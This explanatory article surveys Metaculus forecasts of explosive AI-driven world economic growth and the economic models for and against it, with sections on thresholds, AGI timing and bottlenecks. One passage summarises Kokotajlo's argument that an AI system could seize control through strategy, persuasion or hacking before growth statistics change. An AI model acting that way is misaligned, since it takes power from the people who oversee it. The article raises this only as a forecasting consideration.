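# Metaculus forecasts of explosive world economic growth from AI

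## What the Metaculus questions ask and what forecasters have answered

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events and earn scores for accuracy. Since March 2018 it has hosted questions on whether and when the world economy will grow at unprecedented rates, with advanced artificial intelligence as the suspected cause. The most common threshold is 30% growth in one year, about ten times the recent rate, and growth above it is called explosive growth. Most economists think explosive growth is unlikely. Metaculus forecasters are more divided, and their combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 50% chance of such a year by late 2059.

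Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, collects forecasts on "topics of global importance". Users enter a probability for yes-or-no questions and a probability distribution for questions about a date or an amount. The site combines these entries into one forecast, the community prediction, which behaves like a median. Matthew Barnett's question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed…* (2020) concerns the chance of 30% growth in the years after human-level AI. In autumn 2024 its community prediction was 57%, the same as the median of the individual forecasts, while the mean was 51.7%.

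The site also publishes a range around most of its figures. For a date or an amount, the range is the middle half of the combined distribution, with a 25% chance that the answer falls on each side. For a yes-or-no question, it shows how much forecasters disagree. In December 2024, the figure on Barnett's question was 59% with a range of 25% to 75%, so even the middle half of Metaculus forecasters included both people who thought explosive growth improbable and people who thought it probable.

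Metaculus settles each question by written rules called resolution criteria. Some questions resolve within months. In 2026, for example, forecasters expected Italy's gas stores to be 54.7% full on 15 May, and the question resolved to the measured figure of 54.26%. Most of the growth questions will not resolve before the late 2040s, and one is scheduled to resolve in December 2170. They are about gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, called world GDP in some questions. "Real" GWP is GWP adjusted for inflation.

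### Where the thresholds come from

An economy that grows at a steady annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3% a year, roughly the average since 1900 according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubling takes about 23 years. At 30%, it takes about 2.6 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 18.9% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

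The 30% figure goes back to Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's who wrote a draft report on when "transformative" AI might arrive. Cotra defined the term by AI's effects rather than its internal workings, requiring an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The Metaculus user nostramus quoted the reasoning in the background to a growth question. GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows at 2–3% a year, so a second tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20–30%. Cotra added that output would then more than double within four years. This holds even at 20% a year, when output would grow by a factor of 2.07 in that time. Davidson used the top of the range as the threshold for explosive growth in the Open Philanthropy report.

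Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had arrived at a similar number in a 2018 essay on how abruptly AI might change the world. He proposed testing whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, the world will have a few years of extraordinary growth before growth becomes faster still. If it doesn't, the economy will jump from near-normal growth to far faster growth with little in between. The test became the Metaculus question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval…* (2018), which opened on 29 March of that year. A four-year doubling requires almost exactly the growth rate at the lower edge of Cotra's range, although Christiano was interested in the order of events and Cotra in their size.

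The 20–30% growth in Cotra's definition is what would follow if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable. A system could meet that standard while regulation, slow construction or habit kept it out of most of the economy, and GWP would then grow much as before. The Metaculus growth questions are about actual output.

### The first year above 130%

The most direct question asks in which year the world's real GDP will first exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Using the highest previous level prevents a recovery from a slump from counting as explosive growth. For example, if a war cut output from 100 to 70 and output returned to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36% in a year but would still be below its pre-war peak. The question would stay open until output passed 130. If there has been no slump, the test is the same as growth of more than 30% over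 the previous year.

The median answer was 31 March 2051 in autumn 2024 and October 2050 in July 2025. It then moved later: Metaculus showed January 2055 in October 2025, and a copy from 26 February 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Transformative AI Date* shows October 2059. The number of forecasters was 114 in both October and February, so new forecasters probably did not cause the shift of nearly five years between those months.

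In February 2026, the middle half of the forecast distribution ran from August 2038 to 2134. Forecasters thus gave a 25% chance that explosive growth would come within about twelve years, and a 25% chance that it would take more than a century or never come. Both ends of the range were earlier in October 2025, at December 2035 and 2123.

Metaculus also has a question about the technology itself, *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), which Barnett wrote with the user will_aldred. Longterm Wiki summarises its standard as AI able to compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years. In July 2025 its median was June 2037, thirteen years earlier than the median for the 130% question. By February 2026 its median was May 2040, and the gap had widened to nineteen years. The gap is roughly what one would expect if many forecasters think powerful AI will take a long time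 to show up in measured output. It may also be partly due to differences in who answered, since 169 people had forecast on one question and 114 on the other.

### Growth after AGI

Several questions count time from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, though each defines it differently. Barnett's question, which uses the term "human-level" AI, is whether the economy will grow 30% in a single year within 15 years of that point. The forecast was 57% in autumn 2024 and 58% in October 2025. The wording does not mention earlier peaks in output, so it appears that a sharp recovery from a slump could count.

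In the Metaculus question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed…*, nostramus asks for the gap between AGI and the first year in which world real GDP is 25% above every previous year. The 25% threshold is the middle of Cotra's range. The median answer was 3.43 years in autumn 2024, 4.16 in July 2025, 3.36 in October 2025, 5.05 in June 2026 and 3.35 in July 2026. Fewer than 70 people have answered, so these changes probably mean little. The lower end of the distribution is more informative. In February 2026 the lower quartile was −1.24 years, where a negative number means that the growth comes before AGI. Forecasters therefore put more than a quarter of their probability on that outcome. It could happen if narrower systems automated a great deal of work, or if the definition of AGI were so demanding that the economy changed before any system met it.

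Forecasts are much lower on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024). In June 2025 the median was 9.45%, with a middle half from 3.9% to 23.3% and a 2.5% chance of growth above 100%. At some point between July and October 2026, the median was 7.41%, and the middle half ran from 3.4% to 11.6%, so its upper end had halved. The number of forecasters had risen only from 32 to 35, so a few revised forecasts could explain the change. Growth of 7% would still be more than double the recent rate, and would double the world economy every ten years or so. This is hard to reconcile with a 58% chance of a year with 30% growth within fifteen years of human-level AI, though both forecasts can be right if the acceleration comes late in that period.

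### How fast, and in what order

Christiano's test has drawn more forecasters than any other growth question, 224 by June 2026, and their answer has stayed close to 57%. In April 2025 the middle half of individual forecasts lay between 40% and 65%, a much narrower spread than on Barnett's question. Any one-year doubling also falls inside some four-year interval, so the answer depends on whether a four-year doubling is complete first. Forecasters who give a high probability are therefore confident that any acceleration would be gradual enough for people to notice, but not necessarily that there will be one.

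William Kiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020) sets a deadline instead of asking which doubling comes first. Its forecast rose from 34% in autumn 2024 to 43% in October 2025. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete…* (2022), a milder version of Christiano's test, asks whether an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. These doublings correspond to growth of about 9% and 41% a year. The forecast was 61% in September 2025.

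Other questions set no threshold for explosive growth and have forecasters predict a number instead. Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be…* is about the highest growth in any single year of the 21st century. In August 2026, the median forecast was 11.3%, with an interquartile range of 7.2% to 28.9%. Those forecasters gave slightly less than a one-in-four chance of growth of at least 30% in some year before 2101, which is hard to reconcile with even odds of such growth by 2059.

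In June 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) was December 2052, with a 20% chance of a date after 2170. That median was two years later than the one forecast at about the same time for a year of 30% growth, although the 6% threshold sounds far easier to reach. The gap is less strange than it looks because nine years of 3% growth and one of 30% average 5.4% a year, which is close to 6%. If the two groups of forecasters think alike, which nobody can check, they expect growth to jump rather than rise gradually through 5% and 6% over several decades.

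The long tail is clearest in the forecasts for Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047…* (2020). In January 2025 the median was $348 trillion at 2020 prices, but forecasters gave a 25% chance of more than $1,115 trillion and a 5.4% chance of more than $100,000 trillion, roughly a thousand times the world economy of 2020. Growth of 30% a year from 2025 to 2047 would multiply output only about 320 times, so forecasters gave some probability to growth well beyond what people in this debate usually mean by explosive.

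Forecasters do not seem to expect explosive growth soon. On Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020), the median was 3.79% in November 2025 and 4.39% in June 2026, with the middle half of the forecast between 2.9% and 6.0%. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters also gave the United States a 12% chance of setting a new growth record by 2030. Another question, *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%, how many FLOP…*, is about how much computation the largest AI training run will have used before the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. Its median rose about fifteenfold between February and June 2026, to 5.5×10³⁰, but only eight people had answered, so it is probably best to ignore the number.

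The table gives the earliest and latest readings for the main questions.

| Question | Earlier reading | Latest reading | Source and date of latest | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year real world GDP exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | March 2051 (autumn 2024) | October 2059 | Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | 114 |
| 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 57% (autumn 2024) | 58% | Metaculus, October 2025 | 174 |
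| Years from AGI to a 25% rise over the earlier peak | 3.43 (autumn 2024) | 3.35 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 69 |
| Average annual growth five years after AGI | 9.45% (June 2025) | 7.41% | Metaculus, July–October 2026 | 35 |
| Four-year doubling before 2050 | 34% (autumn 2024) | 40% | Metaculus, June 2026 | 94 |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | 57% (April 2025) | 56% | Metaculus, June 2026 | 224 |
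| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | – | 61% | Metaculus, September 2025 | 45 |
| Highest growth in any year this century | 11.2% (November 2025) | 11.3% | Metaculus, August 2026 | 52 |
| Ten-year average growth above 6% | December 2052 (June 2025) | January 2053 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 37 |
| Real GWP in 2047, trillions of 2020 dollars | 348 (January 2025) | 311 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 54 |

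### Whether output is the thing to watch

In a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to judging AI timelines by GDP growth. People who worry about AI want to know how long they have to prepare before it is too late to change the outcome. Kokotajlo argued that this point could come before GDP accelerates. An AI system could take control while growth statistics still looked ordinary, because skill at strategy, persuasion or hacking can bring power long before it adds much to measured output.

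The objection applies to reading a median of 2059 as the date when AI becomes dangerous, not to using the forecasts to predict growth. Its strength depends on how long capable systems would exist before output responded. The Metaculus medians put that gap at about three years if measured from AGI to a 25% rise in output, and at nearly two decades if measured from transformative AI to the first year of 30% growth.

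## The case for explosive growth and its use of the forecasts

The argument for explosive growth starts from long-run economic history. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, but over the past ten thousand years the growth of the world economy has sped up greatly. Davidson (2021) pointed out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in gross world product (GWP) took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. Someone in 1750 who ruled out 3% growth because it had never happened would have been wrong, so the lack of any precedent for 30% growth is weak evidence against it by itself.

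### Roodman's model

Davidson's colleague David Roodman turned this pattern into a forecast by fitting a growth model to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. In the model, labour, capital and technology are all accumulable inputs to production, meaning they can be increased by investing output. A larger economy adds to all of them faster, so its growth rate rises as it grows. The fitted model gives a 50% chance of a first year of explosive growth by 2043, and an 80% chance that that year falls between 2034 and 2065.

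If the trend continued a little further, output would approach infinity by 2047. Critics have taken this impossible result as a reason to distrust such models. Davidson replied in the Open Philanthropy report that most scientific models work only within limits. Physical constraints must end the acceleration at some point, but possibly well after growth passes 30%.

The ancient figures are poor, but when Roodman moved the data points to the ends of their uncertainty ranges, the median date changed by less than five years. A bigger problem is that the model overpredicts recent growth. Its median prediction for 2020 was 7%, more than double the actual trend. Davidson therefore built a variant that starts from the current growth rate. Its median is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870, and Davidson gave it more weight than the original as a pure extrapolation from past data. The Metaculus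 median of 2059 falls between the two models' medians.

### The loop between ideas and people

Extending a curve makes sense only if whatever caused the acceleration will operate again. Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop. A small, poor population thinks of better farming techniques, the extra food supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives an example in which every 100 ideas allow the population to double. The first 100 take 3,000 years, the next 100 take 1,000 because more people are looking for them, and the third 100 take 300. The loop is powerful because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools make twice as much, and with better technology as well, they make more than twice as much.

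The loop broke around 1880. Families in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, so extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory predicts. Davidson also cited the economist Michael Kremer's study of five regions that were isolated from one another 10,000 years ago. By 1500, their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their initial populations.

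Five regions is a small sample, and most papers on long-run growth instead emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution that raised growth once. That explanation gives less reason to expect another rise, although it does not rule one out. Davidson thought the loop probably played an important part, but acknowledged that the data before 1500 are too uncertain to decide between the two explanations.

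AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop. Suppose a company builds a billion laptops and gives them to the workers who need them most. Output rises, but the next billion laptops help less, and eventually more laptops add almost nothing because nobody is free to use them. If the company can also build AI systems that do whatever a person could do with a laptop, that limit disappears. More output then pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and more output.

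Davidson's requirement is demanding because the AI would have to do most jobs, including frontier research, starting businesses and running factories. Essential tasks that still needed people ("weak links") could hold growth down. Davidson put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than 50%, but admitted to having spent little time on the question.

Davidson's report gives explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%. This combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. An appendix guide in the same report puts the chance by 2100 at about 30%, and a later review quoted 30% as Davidson's estimate given sufficiently advanced AI. The main text shows the working only for the 10% figure.

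Davidson also gave a probability of at least 25% that world economic growth will slow to about 1.4% a year by 2100, a rate at which the economy doubles roughly every 50 years. Growth could slow because ideas are getting harder to find and a population that grows more slowly will supply fewer new researchers. If both probabilities are at their minimums, slow growth is more likely than explosive growth.

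### How strong the loop has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made the argument more precise. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, considered an economy in which AI can do the work of people, so that workers become another kind of machine. Two equations describe it:

Y = A × K^β

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The first equation is about production and the second about research. The symbols have these meanings:

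- Y is output, and A is the level of technology.
- K is the stock of capital, which here includes the computers that run AI workers.
- β measures how strongly output responds to more capital when technology stays the same. If β is 1, doubling the capital doubles output.
- I is investment in research, and λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to it.
- φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology improves.

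If φ is positive, research has to expand to keep technology improving at a constant rate. If research investment doubles, technology can reach a level 2^(λ/φ) times as high before its growth falls below that rate. Doubling everything the economy invests in therefore multiplies output by 2^β directly and by 2^(λ/φ) through technology, or by 2^(λ/φ + β) in total. If λ/φ + β exceeds 1, output more than doubles, the larger output pays for still larger investments, and growth accelerates.

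The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the United States. This estimate is pessimistic, since it implies that research has to grow almost ninefold for technology to double. Even so, β need only exceed 0.68. It should arguably be close to 1, because a second set of identical factories and workers ought to produce as much as the first. Land and other fixed resources reduce β, but they would have to matter a great deal to bring it below 0.68.

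The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but not how soon it reaches 30%. With β at 1, the growth rate in this model rises by about a quarter each time output doubles, so it would take more than ninety years to climb from 3% a year to 30%. Reaching 30% sooner would require rapid growth in the number of AI workers, which people could increase much more quickly than the number of humans.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second calculation leaves out technological progress and finds how cheap an AI worker must be for investment alone to produce 30% growth. The worker must cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power and the hardware prices of the time. At that cost, a savings rate of 20% would be enough, and Western countries have often saved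 that much.

The result depends heavily on the $15,000 cost per worker. By the same formula, a worker costing $30,000 would require the economy to save about 32% of its output, and one costing $150,000 would require it to save everything. The estimate also assumes software as efficient as the brain. However, it holds hardware prices constant, although they have been falling for decades.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 are about even. They warned against putting much confidence in this estimate, because it comes from applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that doing so would probably require lasting global coordination. Open Philanthropy supported the review, and Davidson and Barnett gave feedback on it, so its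 agreement with their work is not independent confirmation.

The review and the most direct Metaculus question define explosive growth by the same 130% rule, so their forecasts are comparable. A median of 2059 implies a better-than-even chance by 2100, so the Metaculus forecasters thought explosive growth somewhat more likely than Erdil and Besiroglu did, and much more likely than Davidson's minimum of 10%.

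### Growth before full automation

The arguments so far mostly concern AI that can replace nearly all human labour. Epoch AI's GATE model simulates the years before that point, when AI can do some tasks and people must do the rest. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI reported that growth in the model could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Growth above 30% required automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the remaining human tasks to slow the economy more.

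They then tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and that workers whose tasks disappear cannot move to other tasks. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

This makes the case less dependent on automating every job, but the model has produced some strange numbers. Its default run had the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. It also put the best level of AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners have committed to the Stargate data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho took this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accepted that investors may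 instead see something missing from the model. GATE does leave out the slow spread of new technology and the robots that manual work would need. It also leaves out general productivity gains, which would push growth up.

They concluded that anyone who gives explosive growth this century less than a 1% or more than a 99% chance is probably overconfident.

### Erdil's essay for Metaculus

Erdil had written about fast growth for Metaculus before the review with Besiroglu. His essay *Hyperbolic takeoff*, about how quickly the world would change once AGI arrived, was one of the winners of the site's AI Progress Essay Contest, which drew more than 20 entries.

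Its model has two stages. In both, x is the output of AI systems and f is the spending on improving them, as fractions of GWP at the time of writing. While people do the research, x grows at a rate of r × f^(1+B). Once AI can do the research, its own output helps to improve it, and the rate becomes r × (x + f)^(1+B). B controls how sharply growth accelerates, and Erdil took a value of about 0.5 from Roodman's fit to economic history. Erdil based the pace, r, on the AI industry, where investment was about $100 billion in 2021 and revenue was expected to rise from $50 billion that year to $60 billion the next. This gives an r of about 3, compared with 0.05 for the history of human civilisation.

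In the second stage, output goes to infinity after x₀^(−B) / (B × r) years, where x₀ is the amount that the world can devote to improving AI when AGI arrives. Erdil treated this moment as the point by which AI would have transformed the economy. If x₀ equaled all of GWP in 2021, this would take eight months. Erdil then replaced the single values with probability distributions and got a median of three months, with the middle half of the results between one month and one year.

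When Erdil used the Metaculus community's forecast of GWP at the arrival of AGI, the median length of the transformation rose from three months to one year, and the middle half of the distribution ran from four months to three years. A larger economy has more to spend on AI, so in this model a later AGI means a faster transformation. In Erdil's own distribution, the median GWP when AGI arrives was e^4.5, or about 90, times its 2021 level. Reaching that level would take about 150 years at 3% growth, so the three-month figure applies to an AGI that arrives very late.

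The difference is larger still with a later forecast. Barnett's *What will be the real world GDP…* asks about the year in which AGI is deployed. In one reading, the median of 52 forecasters was about $165 trillion, only about 1.7 times the GWP that Erdil assumed for 2021. With this value and Erdil's central estimates for everything else, the formula gives about two years.

Erdil also used the model to criticise the Metaculus community, calling one of its forecasts "quite underconfident". In simulations of a gradual transition, in which AI takes over research task by task, growth was typically 30% to 70% in the year before the singularity. Erdil's final estimates were a 75% chance that an eight-year doubling of GWP would come before a two-year doubling, and a 50% chance that a four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling. The community has since put these chances at 61% and 56%.

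Another of Erdil's entries was much more cautious about when growth would accelerate. According to the contest results on Metaculus, it used earlier changes in the pace of economic growth to estimate when the next would come. Its median estimate was that the world economy would first double about ten more times, which would take more than two centuries at 3% growth. To expect an acceleration within about twenty years, a forecaster would need evidence about six times as likely to appear if the acceleration were that close as if it were not. Erdil thought progress in AI had not yet provided such evidence.

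### Barnett's questions and the shared threshold

Barnett contributed to the debate mainly by writing questions. Whoever writes a question chooses its threshold and period, and these choices matter a lot. Metaculus forecasters were far more confident of a single year of 30% growth after human-level AI than of very fast average growth after AGI.

Barnett also argued directly for fast growth in 2023, while at Epoch AI, reasoning that companies can manufacture computing hardware far faster than people can raise children, so a workforce of AI systems could grow and innovate much faster than a human one. Barnett's median date for transformative AI was 2045. GWP growth that met the 130% rule would have counted as transformative, but so would a similar jump in energy use or a collapse in the human population.

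Barnett thought that explosive growth within four years was very unlikely. Barnett estimated that all the AI chips in the world at the time could run only about 10 million AI workers, each with the computing power of a human brain, compared with a human workforce of about 3 billion. Companies would first have to build many more chips, and a new chip factory takes about three years to build.

Davidson's main report does not cite Metaculus. For the arrival of advanced AI, it relies on a survey of AI practitioners and on estimates by Davidson and Cotra. The 30% threshold connects the report to the forecasts, but Metaculus did not get it from the published report, because Barnett's question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed…* opened in January 2020, seventeen months before the report came out.

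## The case for slower growth and its use of the forecasts

Economists can accept that AI will keep improving quickly and still expect growth to stay far below 30%. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun, but that growth above 10% a year in advanced economies is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, but say that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast. Moll has also staked $40,000 on a related claim about US growth (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

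Growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich after 15 years, even though 4–5% sounds modest next to 30%. At 16.6%, they would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would predict much slower growth if they first had to say how rich they expect everyone to be. They are probably right, but people's surprise at a number is weak evidence that it is wrong.

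Moll and Imas agree with the other side that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. Even a textbook model produces an explosion once machines can replace workers. Their objection is that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- Consumers keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
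- Somebody can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research and development.

Some of the five may be unnecessary. In one calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu, investment alone produces 30% growth, without technological progress, if AI workers are cheap enough.

The assumption about spending is probably the hardest to satisfy. When machines took over ploughing and harvesting, food became cheap and farming shrank to a small part of the economy, so further progress in farming now adds little to GDP. If AI makes programming or accounting nearly free, people will spend more of their income on things AI cannot supply, such as land or personal care. Growth will then depend more and more on how fast the supply of those things can rise.

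Moll and Imas say explicitly that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with the Metaculus median of 2059 for the first year of 30% growth. It conflicts with the early part of the distribution. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of such a year by August 2038, within the period when Moll and Imas consider even 10% growth extremely unlikely.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

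The idea that a few slow tasks can hold back a whole economy has its most detailed treatment in a working paper by two Stanford economists. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output and Yᵢ is the output of task i. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is infinite, because the scarcest tasks limit it. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

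Either a worker or a machine can do each task, and firms switch to the machine once it is cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the economy gains only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' in the US sectors they studied. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had improved just as much.

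These historical estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each sector and decide which of them machines were doing in each decade, a step they call "heroic". When they halved the resulting rate of automation, the minimum advantage of machines in the private business sector fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

To show the force of weak links, they calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while everything else stays the same. Output is multiplied by

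(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, or roughly half of all paid work, would raise GDP by less than 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, GDP would more than triple. Epoch AI's GATE model, which readily produces explosive growth, has a default that corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Potlogea and Ho reported that much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a large acceleration in GATE, so σ cannot be the only reason the two models disagree. AI also takes over tasks much sooner in GATE.

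Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in US business, growth in the model rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth in the model explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. If 5% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the historical estimates suggest is close to zero.

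Growth in the computer-industry run must pass 30% some time before 2060, so the Metaculus median of 2059 is close to the case that Jones and Tonetti present as extreme and very far from their other case.

In a journal article on the same ideas, Jones put the possible acceleration at more than 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. The Chinese edition, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), discloses that Jones went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic first approached Jones after the article was finished, so the job probably did not influence it.

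Critics focus on what the model omits. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also lacks digital workers whose numbers grow with investment and a separate loop in which AI improves AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones about how much growth will be constrained. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner.

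### How fast and how completely

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu had the same disagreement in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both assumed AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance, and Clancy, an economist, gave it 10–20%. Their definition requires a lower growth rate than the Metaculus questions do, but it is harder to meet in that one exceptional year would not be enough.

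Clancy mainly argued that automation is nothing new. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Clancy explained this with a model in which inventors must complete all of a large number of tasks. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks and the people who did them move to the rest, but the remaining tasks also become 1% harder. These effects cancel out, so growth stays constant. Growth would accelerate only if automation became much faster or covered every task.

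A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that output is the harmonic mean of many equally weighted tasks, which is a version of Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.5. Workers are spread evenly, each task yields 1 unit, and output is 1. AI then makes half the tasks free, so they no longer limit output, which doubles. If the workers who did them move to the other half, each remaining task yields 2 units and output doubles again:

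1 / (½ × 0 + ½ × ½) = 4

If AI makes half of all tasks free, output can rise to at most four times its starting level while the other half still depend on the same number of equally productive people. More generally, if AI makes a share a of the tasks free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a)². The annual growth rate depends on how long this increase takes.

| Share of tasks that become free | Total rise in output | Growth if it takes 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
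|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 32% a year | 15% | 5% |
| 75% | 16 times | 74% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 100 times | 151% | 58% | 17% |

Automating half the tasks over 30 years gives annual growth of roughly 4–5%, which Moll and Imas take as their baseline, and automating them in five years gives more than 30%. With σ at 0.3, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the total rise would be only 2.7 times, and growth would average 30% only if the change took less than four years. These figures are averages, but most of the Metaculus questions about 30% growth require only one year above 30%, which could happen during a slower transition if progress is uneven.

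The example leaves out investment. A richer economy could spend more on research and on automating the remaining tasks, which would make growth faster than the table shows. Besiroglu relied on this point in his reply to Clancy, arguing that bottlenecks make the remaining human work expensive and so give investors more reason to automate it. Earlier machines took over small parts of production, and each change required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. Companies can also buy more computing power as fast as they can pay for it. Besiroglu expected computing power to grow from enough to automate the first 20% of tasks to enough for 90% within a few decades.

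In the example, going from 20% to 90% multiplies output by 64, which is growth of 23% a year over 20 years or 15% a year over 30. Growth on Besiroglu's timetable could therefore be above or below the threshold of about 20%, unless investment adds a good deal. Besiroglu also argued that persistent bottlenecks could make the eventual explosion larger, because the gains they had held back would arrive all at once when AI took over the last tasks. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, but this is an argument for a later explosion.

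Clancy answered that investors have always had reasons to automate expensive work, and that a century of rising research spending has not raised growth. By the end, both agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to accelerate or become complete. They disagreed about whether AI would cause either, and the historical record cannot settle this because no earlier technology could replace people across most tasks.

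More recent modelling gives a similar picture. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues consider what AI might do by 2030. In their "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the "extreme" one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth rises to 15% a year. Moll and Imas point out that only the extreme scenario reaches double digits. But that scenario is extreme because it assumes fast automation, which those who predict explosive growth expect.

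### How sceptics can read Metaculus

Metaculus forecasts can also support the case for slower growth. The economist Tom Cunningham summed them up as "big capabilities, small impacts" in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, his notes from an October 2025 conference. Forecasters expected rapid progress in AI but seemed to expect economic variables to stay fairly flat over the next hundred years. Cunningham was not arguing for slow growth, and he complained in the same notes that most academic forecasts assume AI will stop improving.

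Cunningham's economic evidence was two long-range forecasts. One was for the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who are in the labour force. The other appears to have been for world GDP growth per person, which the Metaculus user RyanBeck (2022) asked about in *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?*. That question belongs to a joint project with the statistics site Our World in Data, and 73 people had forecast on it by October 2025. Cunningham described both forecasts as smooth over time, which makes sense for questions about a series of years but not for a single date or probability, so the comparison does not seem to have included the questions about 30% growth.

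The omission matters because the two kinds of question can give very different impressions of the same beliefs. RyanBeck's question is about growth in particular years, such as 2032, 2052 and 2122. In October 2025, the Metaculus median for the first year of 30% growth was January 2055. A forecaster with that median would put the chance of such growth by 2052 below 50%, so their median forecast for growth in 2052 could be quite ordinary.

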